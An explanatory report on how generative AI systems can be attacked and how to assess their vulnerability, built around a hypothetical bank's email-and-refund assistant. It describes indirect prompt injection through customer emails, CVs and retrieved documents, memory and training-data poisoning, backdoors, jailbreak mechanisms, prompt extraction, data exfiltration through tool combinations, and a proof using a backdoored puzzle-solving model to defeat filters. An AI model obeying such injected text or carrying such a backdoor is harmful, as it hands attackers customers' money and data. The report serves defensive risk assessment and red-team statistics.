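# How vulnerable new generative AI systems are to cyberattack, and how to assess it

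## What can be attacked in a generative AI system

Generative artificial intelligence produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request, usually one in ordinary language. Its core is a model, a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on enormous collections of data. The most familiar kind, the large language model, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text so far. Companies rarely use a model by itself. They add standing instructions, connect it to documents and databases, sometimes give it a memory and tools, and run everything on servers. A generative AI system is all of these parts together, and attackers can target any of them. A system that can act through its tools, for instance by sending mail or changing a record, is called an agent.

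In August 2023, less than nine months after the launch of ChatGPT, International Monetary Fund staff members Shabsigh and Boukherouaa (2023) concluded in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance* that the full scale of the technology's vulnerability to cyberattack was "yet to be comprehensively understood". They thought the early signs pointed to potentially substantial problems, and that decision makers should think carefully before adopting generative AI on a large scale in sensitive and heavily regulated sectors. They singled out enterprise-level systems, which firms set up for their own use.

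Shabsigh and Boukherouaa named data poisoning, input attacks and jailbreaks as signs of vulnerability. Data poisoning means planting material in training data, retrieved documents or memory so that the system later misbehaves. They were thinking mainly of training data, where an attacker might reduce the model's accuracy or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Input attacks happen while the model is running. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards forbid, and Shabsigh and Boukherouaa wrote that attackers were already succeeding with jailbreaks.

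The note's four paragraphs on cybersecurity give no success rate, count of incidents or estimate of losses. That is forgivable in a note intended as a survey of risks and written when there was little to count. But its warning rests on how plausible the attacks are, and a bank cannot tell from that how often an attack would work.

Two of their premises are also out of date. They thought that poisoning might not yet matter much, because models then learned from and worked with internet data from before 2021, though they added that this could change quickly. Systems that fetch web pages or company files when they answer no longer have that protection. They also reasoned that the output of generative AI "does not consist of decisions but of texts", so it should be used for advice, with a person deciding. An agent's output is still text, but other software carries it out as a command.

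### Vulnerability, exposure and residual risk

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as flaws in program code. For example, a model that follows instructions hidden in a letter has a vulnerability, and so does a refund process that lets one clerk approve any amount.

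Exposure is the set of vulnerabilities an attacker can reach in one deployment, together with the data and actions those vulnerabilities give access to. NIST's glossary entry *Exposure* defines the word more broadly, as the extent to which an organisation is subject to a risk. The narrower meaning is more useful for comparing two uses of the same model.

Suppose a bank uses the same language model for two jobs. In the first, a clerk pastes in a paragraph from a customer's letter and the model rewrites it in plainer English. The model has no tools, memory or access to accounts, and only the clerk sees the result. In the second, the model reads customers' emails as they arrive and can pay refunds. A fraudster then sends the bank a message containing an instruction for the model to do something other than its job. The model has the same flaw in both deployments, but the worst likely result in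 the first is a garbled paragraph that the clerk throws away, while in the second the bank may lose money. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends that when a system calls tools based on a model's output, we assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools.

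Residual risk is the likelihood and size of harm that remain after all safeguards are in place. NIST likewise defines risk by the probability of an event and its impact, and Shared Assessments (2019), a body concerned with supplier risk, repeats a NIST definition in which every threat has its own residual risk. In a hypothetical case, fraudsters send 10,000 malicious emails and one in a thousand works, so ten get through. The bank can lose £50,000 if refunds are capped at £5,000 each, but only £500 if the cap is £50. The lower cap does not fix the model or prevent the same ten emails from extracting account data, which is a separate threat with its own residual risk.

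### A bank's assistant, part by part

The second deployment, with a few more parts, is the running example. A hypothetical bank's assistant reads incoming customer emails, looks up account records, drafts replies and can issue refunds. This design is ordinary. FINRA's *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, gives nearly the same example of an agent that reads an email, extracts the relevant data, queries internal databases and composes a response with no person involved.

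Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attackers' aims into four groups in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST classification of attacks. An attacker may want to stop the system working for others (availability), make it produce wrong results that suit the attacker (integrity), obtain restricted information (privacy), or bypass the owner's limits on what it produces (misuse). The classification also groups attackers by what they control: some of the training data, the model itself, the documents the system reads, or only the questions they ask it. An attacker needs only an email account to control some of the documents this assistant reads.

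**The model and its training data.** Developers train large models on text from many public sources, and some datasets are lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and change what is on the pages. The bank might then train the model further on its own past correspondence. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa thought enterprise systems particularly vulnerable because the data they are trained on is smaller and more focused. An attacker who tampers with training data can gain lasting influence over the model, for example by planting a backdoor that makes the assistant accept any refund claim containing a certain phrase. In experiments, researchers have planted backdoors that survive later training.

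Models can also leak their training data, because they memorise some of it. Vassilev and colleagues cite results in which certain models revealed details such as email addresses at rates above 8 per cent, though they sometimes attributed them to the wrong person. Someone who already knows part of a record can generally extract more of it. An attacker can also try to copy the model, or at least learn something about how it is built, by sending it carefully chosen queries. A copy is mostly useful for developing further attacks, which is easier when the attacker can inspect a model's inner workings.

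**The prompt.** A prompt is the text that the model receives. It includes the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which at the bank would set the tone of replies and the rules on refunds. Prompt injection is text that makes a system follow an attacker's instructions. It is possible because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream. The injection is direct if the attacker types it and indirect if it sits in content the system reads. A fraudster's email to the bank is an indirect injection, because the bank's staff use the assistant and the fraudster never logs in to anything. The attacker gains control over what the assistant does next, within the limits of its tools.

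Jailbreaks matter less to this bank than to the company that made the model. Someone who wants forbidden content has little reason to ask a bank's customer services for it, though a jailbreak could produce an embarrassing reply in the bank's name. But jailbreak techniques overlap with those of injection. Vassilev and colleagues classify hand-made jailbreaks by mechanism. Some exploit a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put a request in a form that the model can handle but its safety training did not cover, such as an uncommon language. A jailbreak that works across many kinds of forbidden request is called universal.

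Attackers may also want to read the system prompt to learn which refund claims go through. Published guidance differs on how easily prompts leak. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60 per cent of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The March 2026 edition of the UK government's *AI Insights* describes most vendors' products as quite resilient to such leaks, but gives no figure. Both could be true of different systems. Either way, the bank should put nothing in the prompt that would do damage if customers read it. The British guidance also advises against defences that depend on secret knowledge.

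**Retrieved documents.** Many systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant does this with account records and, we assume, the bank's refund policy. Anyone who can change one of those documents can change the answers that depend on it, for every customer, without access to the model. Researchers have shown that a single crafted document can serve several aims. An attacker could use one to make the assistant quote a false policy, hide a true one, or follow an injected instruction. Even the bank's own account records may be unsafe, because they contain payment references, complaint forms and other fields that outsiders filled in.

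**Memory.** Some agents keep notes from one session to the next. An agent that can record a customer's preference for short replies can also record a sentence that an attacker slipped into an email, such as a false statement that staff have already verified the sender. Deleting the email does not delete the note, so the agent may still misbehave a month later, even if that day's emails contain nothing suspicious.

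**Tools and permissions.** The assistant's tools let it search accounts, write drafts and pay refunds. Its permissions determine whose accounts it can search and how much it can refund. Most of the damage happens through these tools, and the attacker doesn't need to break in. FINRA explains that prompt injection misuses access the system legitimately has. David C prefers an older name for this kind of flaw, the "confused deputy", in which a component with high privileges makes a request on behalf of someone with low privileges.

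Tools that seem low-risk alone can be dangerous in combination. An attacker gains nothing from an account search tool if the results stay inside the bank, and a drafting tool without access to account data has little to leak. Together, they can put one customer's balance in a letter to another, which will go out unless a clerk notices. Researchers have also made systems leak private data without producing a draft for a clerk to check. The system requests a web address that the attacker controls and includes the data in the request.

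The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a system only the data and actions its task needs. David C passes on a stricter version from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the bank's assistant should not be able to pay a refund when it has just read a customer's email, because customers may not pay themselves refunds. The rule therefore forbids the feature that makes the assistant worth buying, and a bank that keeps that feature needs some control outside the model, such as the £50 cap or a clerk's approval.

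**The serving software.** The model depends on web servers, databases, login pages, logs and libraries of other people's code. Vassilev and colleagues note that AI is software and inherits many of software's familiar weaknesses. An out-of-date library might let an intruder run programs on the bank's server. A badly configured log store might expose every conversation. Someone might steal an administrator's password. In each case the attacker gets the customer data, and possibly the refund tool, without sending the model any text, so perfect resistance to injection would not have helped.

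Some flaws arise where the AI model connects to conventional software. If the assistant's output goes into a database command unchecked, an attacker who can influence the output can also influence the database. Attackers can also drive up the cost of running the system, since suppliers usually charge by the amount of text a model handles. *AI Insights* lists "denial of wallet" among the attacks, in which someone makes a system consume so much that its owner can no longer afford to run it. One easy way to begin such an attack is to inject an instruction that makes the model carry out a long and pointless task before answering.

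Attackers can reach a bank's AI system through its outside suppliers. Few banks train their own models. They rent access to one or download one, and often buy plug-ins and entire products too. A break-in at a supplier may expose the data of all its clients, and a model or plug-in may already be malicious when the bank receives it. Small firms depend most on their suppliers' controls, according to FINRA, while large firms have more internal systems connected, so an injection can reach more data. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa worried that if many institutions rely on a few providers, a single failure can hit all of them. A supplier can also change a bank's exposure simply by replacing the model. *AI Insights* cautions that safeguards seldom carry over fully from one version to the next.

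The OWASP GenAI Security Project, a community of security specialists, ranks the risks in applications that use language models. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means a system has more power to act than it should. Supply chains are fourth and poisoning is fifth. Almost every risk on the list applies to some part of the bank's assistant. The exception is misinformation, ranked seventh, which needs no attacker because a model can be wrong on its own. OWASP drew on research into thousands of real incidents, but the ranking doesn't show how often prompt injection succeeds or how much damage it does.

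### AI as the target and AI as the attacker's tool

Generative AI can be an attacker's tool or the target of an attack. The IMF note's passage on cybersecurity begins with AI as a tool, describing criminals who use it to write better phishing emails or to imitate people in sound and video. The victim, such as a pensioner who receives a convincing letter written by a model, may own no AI at all. AI is the target when a fraudster writes a letter that takes control of a bank's AI assistant. The categories overlap, most obviously when someone jailbreaks a public chatbot to use it against somebody else. But the defences are different, and criminals' ability to write good phishing emails with AI does not show that the bank's assistant is vulnerable.

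Attackers' use of AI affects the security of AI systems in one respect, which is time. Attackers can use models to search ordinary software for flaws, including the software that AI systems run on. They can also automate attacks on a model by having a second model write candidate jailbreaks and a third judge the target's answers, so that the attempts improve without human involvement. Figures for software in general suggest that defenders have less time than they did. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, reports for the security firm Mandiant that the mean time to exploit has fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average use a flaw a week before a fix exists. The security vendor Rapid7 found that the median time between publication of a flaw and its entry in the US government's catalogue of flaws under attack fell from 8.5 days to five (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI-Enabled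 Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*). Rapid7 attributes the fall partly to AI and automation, but how much they contributed is unknown, and neither figure is specific to AI systems. Fixing a model can also take longer than fixing the software around it, because retraining and retesting are far slower than an overnight patch.

Defenders can use the same methods in red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with permission, either by hand or with an attacking model. In an adaptive attack, the tester revises the attack in response to the defence it meets. The result is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, sessions or targets in which an attack works. The rate depends heavily on which of these is counted. Suppose the bank's testers try each of 20 fraudulent requests ten times, and eight of the 200 attempts work, spread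 across six requests. The success rate per attempt is 4 per cent. The share of requests that worked at least once in ten tries, written ASR@10, is 30 per cent. The second figure matters more to the bank if a fraudster can send ten emails as easily as one.

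## Why the weaknesses cannot all be listed in advance

The bank's testers tried 20 fraudulent requests of their own choosing, but a fraudster could write one they didn't try. The bank would like a complete list of the fraudulent requests that work or, better still, a fix that makes the list unnecessary. Programmers have such a fix for SQL injection, one of the best-known flaws in ordinary software, but David C argues that prompt injection may never have one.

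### Data that runs as an instruction

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose the bank's website has a box for a customer's surname, and the program behind it builds a database command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. If an attacker types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database receives it as part of the command and runs it. This can let the attacker copy or alter the entire database.

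The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command before it receives the surname, so it treats an attacker's fragment as a surname and finds no matching customer. The programmer doesn't have to anticipate every fragment an attacker might type, because the fix works for all of them.

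A language model has no equivalent of the gap. It receives the bank's standing instructions and the customer's email as one stream of tokens (words and pieces of words), and both affect its prediction of the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the system to approve him, and nothing inside the model marks the recruiter's request as a command and the candidate's sentence as text to be assessed.

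Developers can make the model less likely to obey the email by training it to give the bank's instructions priority, marking outside text, or running a detector for suspicious messages. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. They are worthwhile because they reduce the chance that an attack works, whereas a parameterised query eliminates the chance of SQL injection.

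He therefore prefers the older name, the confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

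Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to keep the two apart. He favours replacing file names with "capabilities", each of which identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file, but cannot give it one for the billing file because he doesn't have one.

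The bank's assistant is in the compiler's position when it reads a fraudster's email, because it has permission to pay refunds and the fraudster does not. But Hardy's cure depends on separate pieces of the compiler's code handling statistics and debugging output, so that each job can use its own permission. In the assistant, a single calculation takes in both the email and the refund policy and produces the call to the refund tool. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason. In his view, the system's owner can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and if the remaining risk is intolerable, the job may not suit a language model.

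*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, tries to turn this argument into a proof. A model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers, and the word "refund" becomes the same list whether the bank or a fraudster wrote it. Pant and colleagues ask how accurately a detector could tell, from numbers inside the model, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2. TV, the total variation distance, ranges from 0, when the two kinds of text produce identical patterns of numbers, to 1, when the patterns never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

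The overlap is obvious for single tokens. Deeper in the model, where each token's numbers also reflect its position and the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than prove it. This is a strong assumption, because training might in principle push the two kinds of text apart. Their paper is useful because it states exactly what would have to be true for separation to fail, but it does not establish how large the error is in any real model.

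### Rewording, specification and change

Even without this flaw in the model, a complete list would face three obstacles. The most obvious is the number of possible inputs. A model that handles 100,000 different tokens can receive 10<sup>100</sup> different 20-token messages. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones include a vast number of ways to ask for the same thing, which is why David C is wary of filters that block known phrases. Gibberish can also get past a model's safeguards. Pant and colleagues cite experiments in which adding meaningless strings to a forbidden request made several models comply.

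A huge number of possible inputs, however, is a serious problem only when no rule covers them all. The surname box also accepts more strings than anyone could test, but the parameterised query handles all of them safely.

Finding such a rule requires a specification, a statement of what correct behaviour is. For the surname box, this takes one line. For the assistant, "ignore instructions in emails" would not work, because customers email the bank with requests. The same email asking for a refund to a new account might come from a customer who has moved banks or from a thief. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, had similar difficulty defining the bad outputs a model should avoid. Developers speak of alignment with human values, but she says in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that those values "seem to be a moving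 target".

The same difficulty arose in image recognition before chatbots, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) describe in *Lecture 18*, notes on a lecture that the computer scientist Greg Gluch gave at MIT. Researchers struggled to define formally what makes a stop sign with stickers on it still "the same object". In 2020, Goldwasser and others proposed avoiding this problem by letting the system abstain. They proved that a classifier with enough training examples will nearly always either answer correctly or decline, even on inputs that an attacker has chosen. The proof assumes that the true rule for correct answers belongs to a known family of rules simple enough to learn. Nobody has such a family for deciding which emails deserve a refund, but a bank can still let its assistant pass doubtful cases to a clerk.

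A complete list would also go out of date. Hardy insists that the compiler's code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory, although nobody had changed that code. If the bank gives its assistant a tool for changing customers' addresses, a previously harmless injected instruction may cause a new bank card to be sent to a thief. The number of combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Six tools make 15 pairs, and a seventh adds six more. A new data source brings in text by new authors, and a new version of the supplier's model may react differently to every message on the list.

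Ordinary software changes too, and Hardy's compiler was vulnerable even though it contained no AI. But software developers can compare the old and new code line by line, while comparing the billions of numbers in two versions of a model does not reveal which emailed instructions the new version will follow.

### A theorem about filters

Many developers put a filter in front of the model. The filter is a smaller program that reads each prompt and rejects harmful ones. A perfect filter would stop every harmful prompt, just as a parameterised query stops any surname from being run as a database command. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that a filter that uses much less computation than the model cannot be perfect for every model.

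Their theorem on prompts rests on these assumptions:

- The filter is much faster than the model. If the model takes time *t* for each token, the filter has less than about *t*<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, for example, a filter guarding a model that takes a million steps would have to finish in well under a thousand.
- Innocent prompts are plentiful and varied, and the filter must let them through. Otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.
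- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers working in parallel.

For any model and any source of innocent prompts that meet these conditions, the theorem guarantees that someone could construct a second model, along with a generator of attack prompts that make that second model produce harmful output. The second model behaves exactly like the original on almost all innocent prompts. No filter within the time limit can tell the attack prompts from innocent ones, except with a small advantage that shrinks as the puzzles become more secure.

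The standard time-lock puzzle uses repeated squaring. The solver squares a number *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, which is the product of two secret prime numbers. In a toy version, *n* is 77, the starting number is 2, and there are ten squarings, so the answer is the remainder when 2<sup>1024</sup> is divided by 77. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. She subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, 6 and 10, to get 60. She then divides the exponent 1,024 by 60, keeps the remainder 4, and works out 2<sup>4</sup>, which is 16. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. Ten take almost no time, but a puzzle-maker can demand billions, with an *n* too large for anyone to factor. Nobody has proved that there is no other shortcut, though cryptographers' decades of experience suggest there isn't one.

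In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and disguises the result as a string of random digits. Text generators use random digits to choose among possible next words, so the attacker can feed the disguised puzzle to a model that generates innocent prompts. The model then produces a prompt that looks like any other. A second model, the target of the attack, works backwards from the prompt to the digits, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the digits look random. A filter that could reliably detect these prompts could be used to break the puzzle.

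A bigger filter doesn't easily solve the problem. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that if the filter were as capable as the model, the owner could use it in place of the model, and would then have to worry about attacks on the filter. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that capable. In a related result, Ball and colleagues prove that filters that check the model's answers can fail even when they have more computing time than the model, if the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. An example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

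The main theorem is limited because it relies on a second model built to solve puzzles and obey the instructions it finds in them, which this report would call a backdoor. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, concedes that this model "may exhibit contrived behavior". Marinov and Fitzgerald add that the theorem does not show that an arbitrary model already in use can be jailbroken, so it proves much less than the headline in Quanta Magazine suggests. It does rule out a low-compute filter that is guaranteed to work whatever model is behind it, which matters to a bank that rents a model it cannot inspect.

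Ball and colleagues also tested two real filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard let 34 per cent through and ShieldGemma 79 per cent. Disguising the prompts raised Llama Guard's figure to between 66 and 88 per cent, depending on the disguise. The disguised prompts illustrate the gap in computing power between filter and model. But each filter also missed hundreds of undisguised prompts, and those failures are unrelated to the theorem.

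Another impossibility result concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that no wrapper can do all three of the following: give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every output safe. If prompts lie along a line of rising harmfulness, the wrapper must leave every prompt below the safety limit unchanged. Because its rewrites can't change abruptly between similar prompts, it must also leave unchanged the prompt exactly at the limit, which does not count as safe.

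A computer has checked the proof, but a prompt exactly at the limit is not a serious failure. Bhatt and colleagues need a further condition on how steeply harmfulness rises to show that clearly harmful prompts also survive the defence. The theorem also doesn't apply to a defence that makes the jump by rejecting a prompt outright. Many real filters do this, so the result restricts practical defences less than the paper's title suggests.

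### Why an attack that exists may still fail

These theorems concern the worst case, but a bank needs to know whether a fraudster can find a working attack against its own assistant, and how long that would take. It can only find out by experiment. Pant and colleagues report that attackers have broken many defences within weeks of publication. But David C expects attackers to have to refine their attempts, so a bank that logs failed calls to its tools may notice them before they succeed.

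The theorems also do not rule out controls in ordinary code, such as the £50 cap on refunds. A fraudster may persuade the model to request £5,000, but nothing in his email can change the cap. Pant and colleagues expressly exempt systems in which software outside the model decides whether a tool may run, and Bhatt and colleagues exempt human review. The lack of a full specification also matters less here. Nobody can specify every good reply to a customer, but "no refund above £50" is a complete rule, and a programmer can check that the code enforces it. The cap still allows fraudulent refunds of £50 or less.

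David C writes that it is "very possible" that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, but he does not claim to prove this, and he is describing current models. Future models might keep instructions and data apart. Pant and colleagues mention designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or block untrusted text from influencing certain decisions, and their theorem does not apply to these. But an assistant cannot deal with a customer's email unless the email can influence its actions. David C's judgement seems right for the models he describes, but it is a prediction about research, and a bank should revisit it when the designs change.

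### The record of ordinary software

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in ordinary software either. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, publishes a yearly ranking of the most dangerous types of software weakness. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025), the latest ranking draws on 39,080 recorded flaws. That figure includes only flaws that people found and reported, and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. Banks still rely on this software, and an unknown number of flaws is not a sufficient reason to reject generative AI, because the same reasoning would rule out computers in general.

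Ordinary code and AI models differ in how reliably developers can repair them. When someone reports a flaw in ordinary code, a developer can usually find the faulty lines, change them and check that the attack no longer works. Sometimes, as with the surname box, the change stops every attack of that kind. A developer who trains a model to resist one malicious email cannot be sure that it will resist the same email reworded.

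SQL injection shows how long it can take to deal with a flaw even when a complete fix exists. According to David C, specialists first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites and few of them were protected. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

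Calling SQL injection "rare" needs some qualification, because it ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. It can be rare on websites and still rank that high, because MITRE ranks types of flaw recorded across all kinds of software, not the share of websites that have them. In its ranking for web applications, OWASP describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact. Attackers seem to use it less than its MITRE rank suggests. MITRE (2025) leaves it out of a companion list of the ten weaknesses that attackers exploit most. Only four of the SQL flaws behind the main ranking are in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited, compared with 20 flaws that let an attacker run operating-system commands.

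Tools that made safe code easier to write contributed a lot to the decline in SQL injection. heise online's *Awareness for Web Security* credits parameterised queries and libraries that write the SQL for programmers, many of whom no longer write any themselves. Generative AI could benefit from the same approach. For example, a toolkit for building assistants could withhold every permission until a developer asks for it, which would protect a firm's customers even if its developers had never heard of prompt injection.

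The repair itself does not carry over, and a closer precedent may be the buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside memory for, and the computer runs the excess as instructions. Pant and colleagues date its discovery to the 1970s and say it took roughly three decades of layered defences to bring it under reasonable control, because no single measure was enough. MITRE still lists three kinds of buffer overflow among its top 25 weaknesses, and ranks the broader error behind them, writing outside the permitted memory, fifth.

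## What a finite number of tests can prove

A bank that cannot list every attack in advance can still test a sample of them. Suppose its testers send the assistant 299 fraudulent emails and it refuses every one. The assistant may be very hard to fool, or the testers may have missed the emails that work. We can use elementary probability to work out how much the result rules out, which is less than 299 refusals in a row might suggest.

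### The rule of three

If every email has the same probability *p* of working, independently of the others, then a single email fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* emails all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 299, this is 4.95 per cent. So if the true rate were 1 per cent or more, all 299 emails would fail less than one time in twenty. With 298 emails the figure is just over 5 per cent, so 299 is the smallest number that brings it below 5 per cent.

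After 299 clean trials, statisticians would say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. The probability that the rate is below 1 per cent may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

The general rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in a medical journal in 1983. The upper limit is about 10 per cent after 30 clean trials and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

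The rule assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the bank's testers try 20 requests ten times each and all 200 attempts fail. If a request that fails once will nearly always fail again, the repeats add almost no information. The testers have then effectively run about 20 trials, and the limit is 14 per cent, not 1.5 per cent. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 200 attempts to the equivalent of about 105. Kaur calls this a rough guide when the reduced number is used in the formula for tests in which every attempt fails, but positive correlation certainly raises the limit. Many public test sets have the same problem, because they contain many prompts built from a few templates.

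Published results often omit information that readers need to make the correction. Kaur cites the AI company Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a stock refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

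### The evidential ceiling

Kaur mainly asks how much a test result should change our minds. The paper is a single-author preprint from the research arm of APIsec, a security company, but the algebra is short enough to check by hand.

It starts with two hypotheses. Perhaps a system produces something harmful in 0.1 per cent of trials, or perhaps its developers have halved that to 0.05 per cent. A tester runs 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set called AdvBench, and sees no harmful output. The probability of a clean sheet is 59 per cent at the higher rate and 77 per cent at the lower. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the result should multiply the odds that the higher rate is the true one:

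[(1 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.0005)]<sup>520</sup> ≈ 0.77

Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 44 per cent. If one prompt had produced harm, the ratio would have been 1.54 and the probability would have risen to 61 per cent. Neither result is decisive. The tester should expect an average of about 0.5 harmful outputs at the higher rate and 0.25 at the lower, so zero is unsurprising at either rate.

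The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. Kaur defines one ceiling for evidence of safety and another for evidence of danger. For a fixed set of prompts, the strongest evidence for the safer hypothesis is a result with no failures, so 520 prompts can never reduce the odds in this example below 0.77 times their starting value. Rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot lower that limit, because it adds no information.

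Finding no harmful outputs is much stronger evidence when the suspected harm is common. Suppose the rate is either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, and the two are thought equally likely. At the higher rate, the same 520 prompts should produce about five harmful outputs. A result of zero is 0.07 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 7 per cent. The table shows how quickly the number of trials needed rises for rarer harms. Its last column gives the number of trials without a harmful output that would cut the odds of the stated rate tenfold, compared with a rate half as high.

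| Suspected rate | Clean trials to put the rate below this with 95% confidence | Clean trials to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Even 100,000 trials without a failure cannot halve the odds if the suspected rate of harm is below about one in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging their test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

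Kaur also claims that where harm is common enough, a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one. For 520 prompts, this holds above a rate of 0.13 per cent. The claim is correct but easy to misread. Above about 0.27 per cent, one failure in 520 is evidence for the *safer* hypothesis, because the less safe hypothesis predicts more failures than that. The comparison also concerns only rates. If a tester's email makes a bank's assistant pay a fraudulent refund, and does so again on a second try, the bank knows that the assistant has a vulnerability, however many other emails it handles safely.

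### Why one skilled tester can outweigh thousands of prompts

The same arithmetic applies to an adaptive attack by a human tester. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the attack's chance of success differs between a weak system and a strong one. Kaur imagines a tester who breaks in 90 per cent of the time if the system is weak and 10 per cent of the time if it is strong. If this tester fails, the likelihood ratio of weak to strong is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A fixed set of prompts with harm rates of 0.1 per cent for the weak system and 0.05 per cent for the strong one would need about 4,400 clean trials to reach the same ratio.

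The 90 and 10 per cent figures are invented, and the comparison with 4,400 prompts holds only if the same weak and strong systems also have those two harm rates. But the example shows why a high attack success rate does not by itself make a good test. A tester who breaks 90 per cent of weak systems and 85 per cent of strong ones learns little from failing. Five failures in a row by that tester are slightly weaker evidence that a system is strong than one failure by the more discriminating tester.

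A tester who sends a hundred emails, each adapted from the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again without knowing what the first tester learned. Kaur warns that evaluators are most likely to abuse the method by counting the hundred emails as separate trials. The tester's 90 per cent success rate also has to be estimated, and the obvious way is to test them on a system with a known weakness. Laboratories often build such systems, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them.

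### What persistence does

A fraudster needs only one success. If an attack works 0.5 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it works at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or 39 per cent. In 1,000 attempts it is almost certain to work. Yet an assistant with this weakness would have a 22 per cent chance of passing the bank's test of 299 emails.

The rule of three gives the attack success rate at which *n* trials would all fail only 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attacker who also makes *n* attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and *n* clean trials are not enough to rule this out. To show with 95 per cent confidence that his chance is below 10 per cent, the bank would need about 28 clean trials for every attempt he will make.

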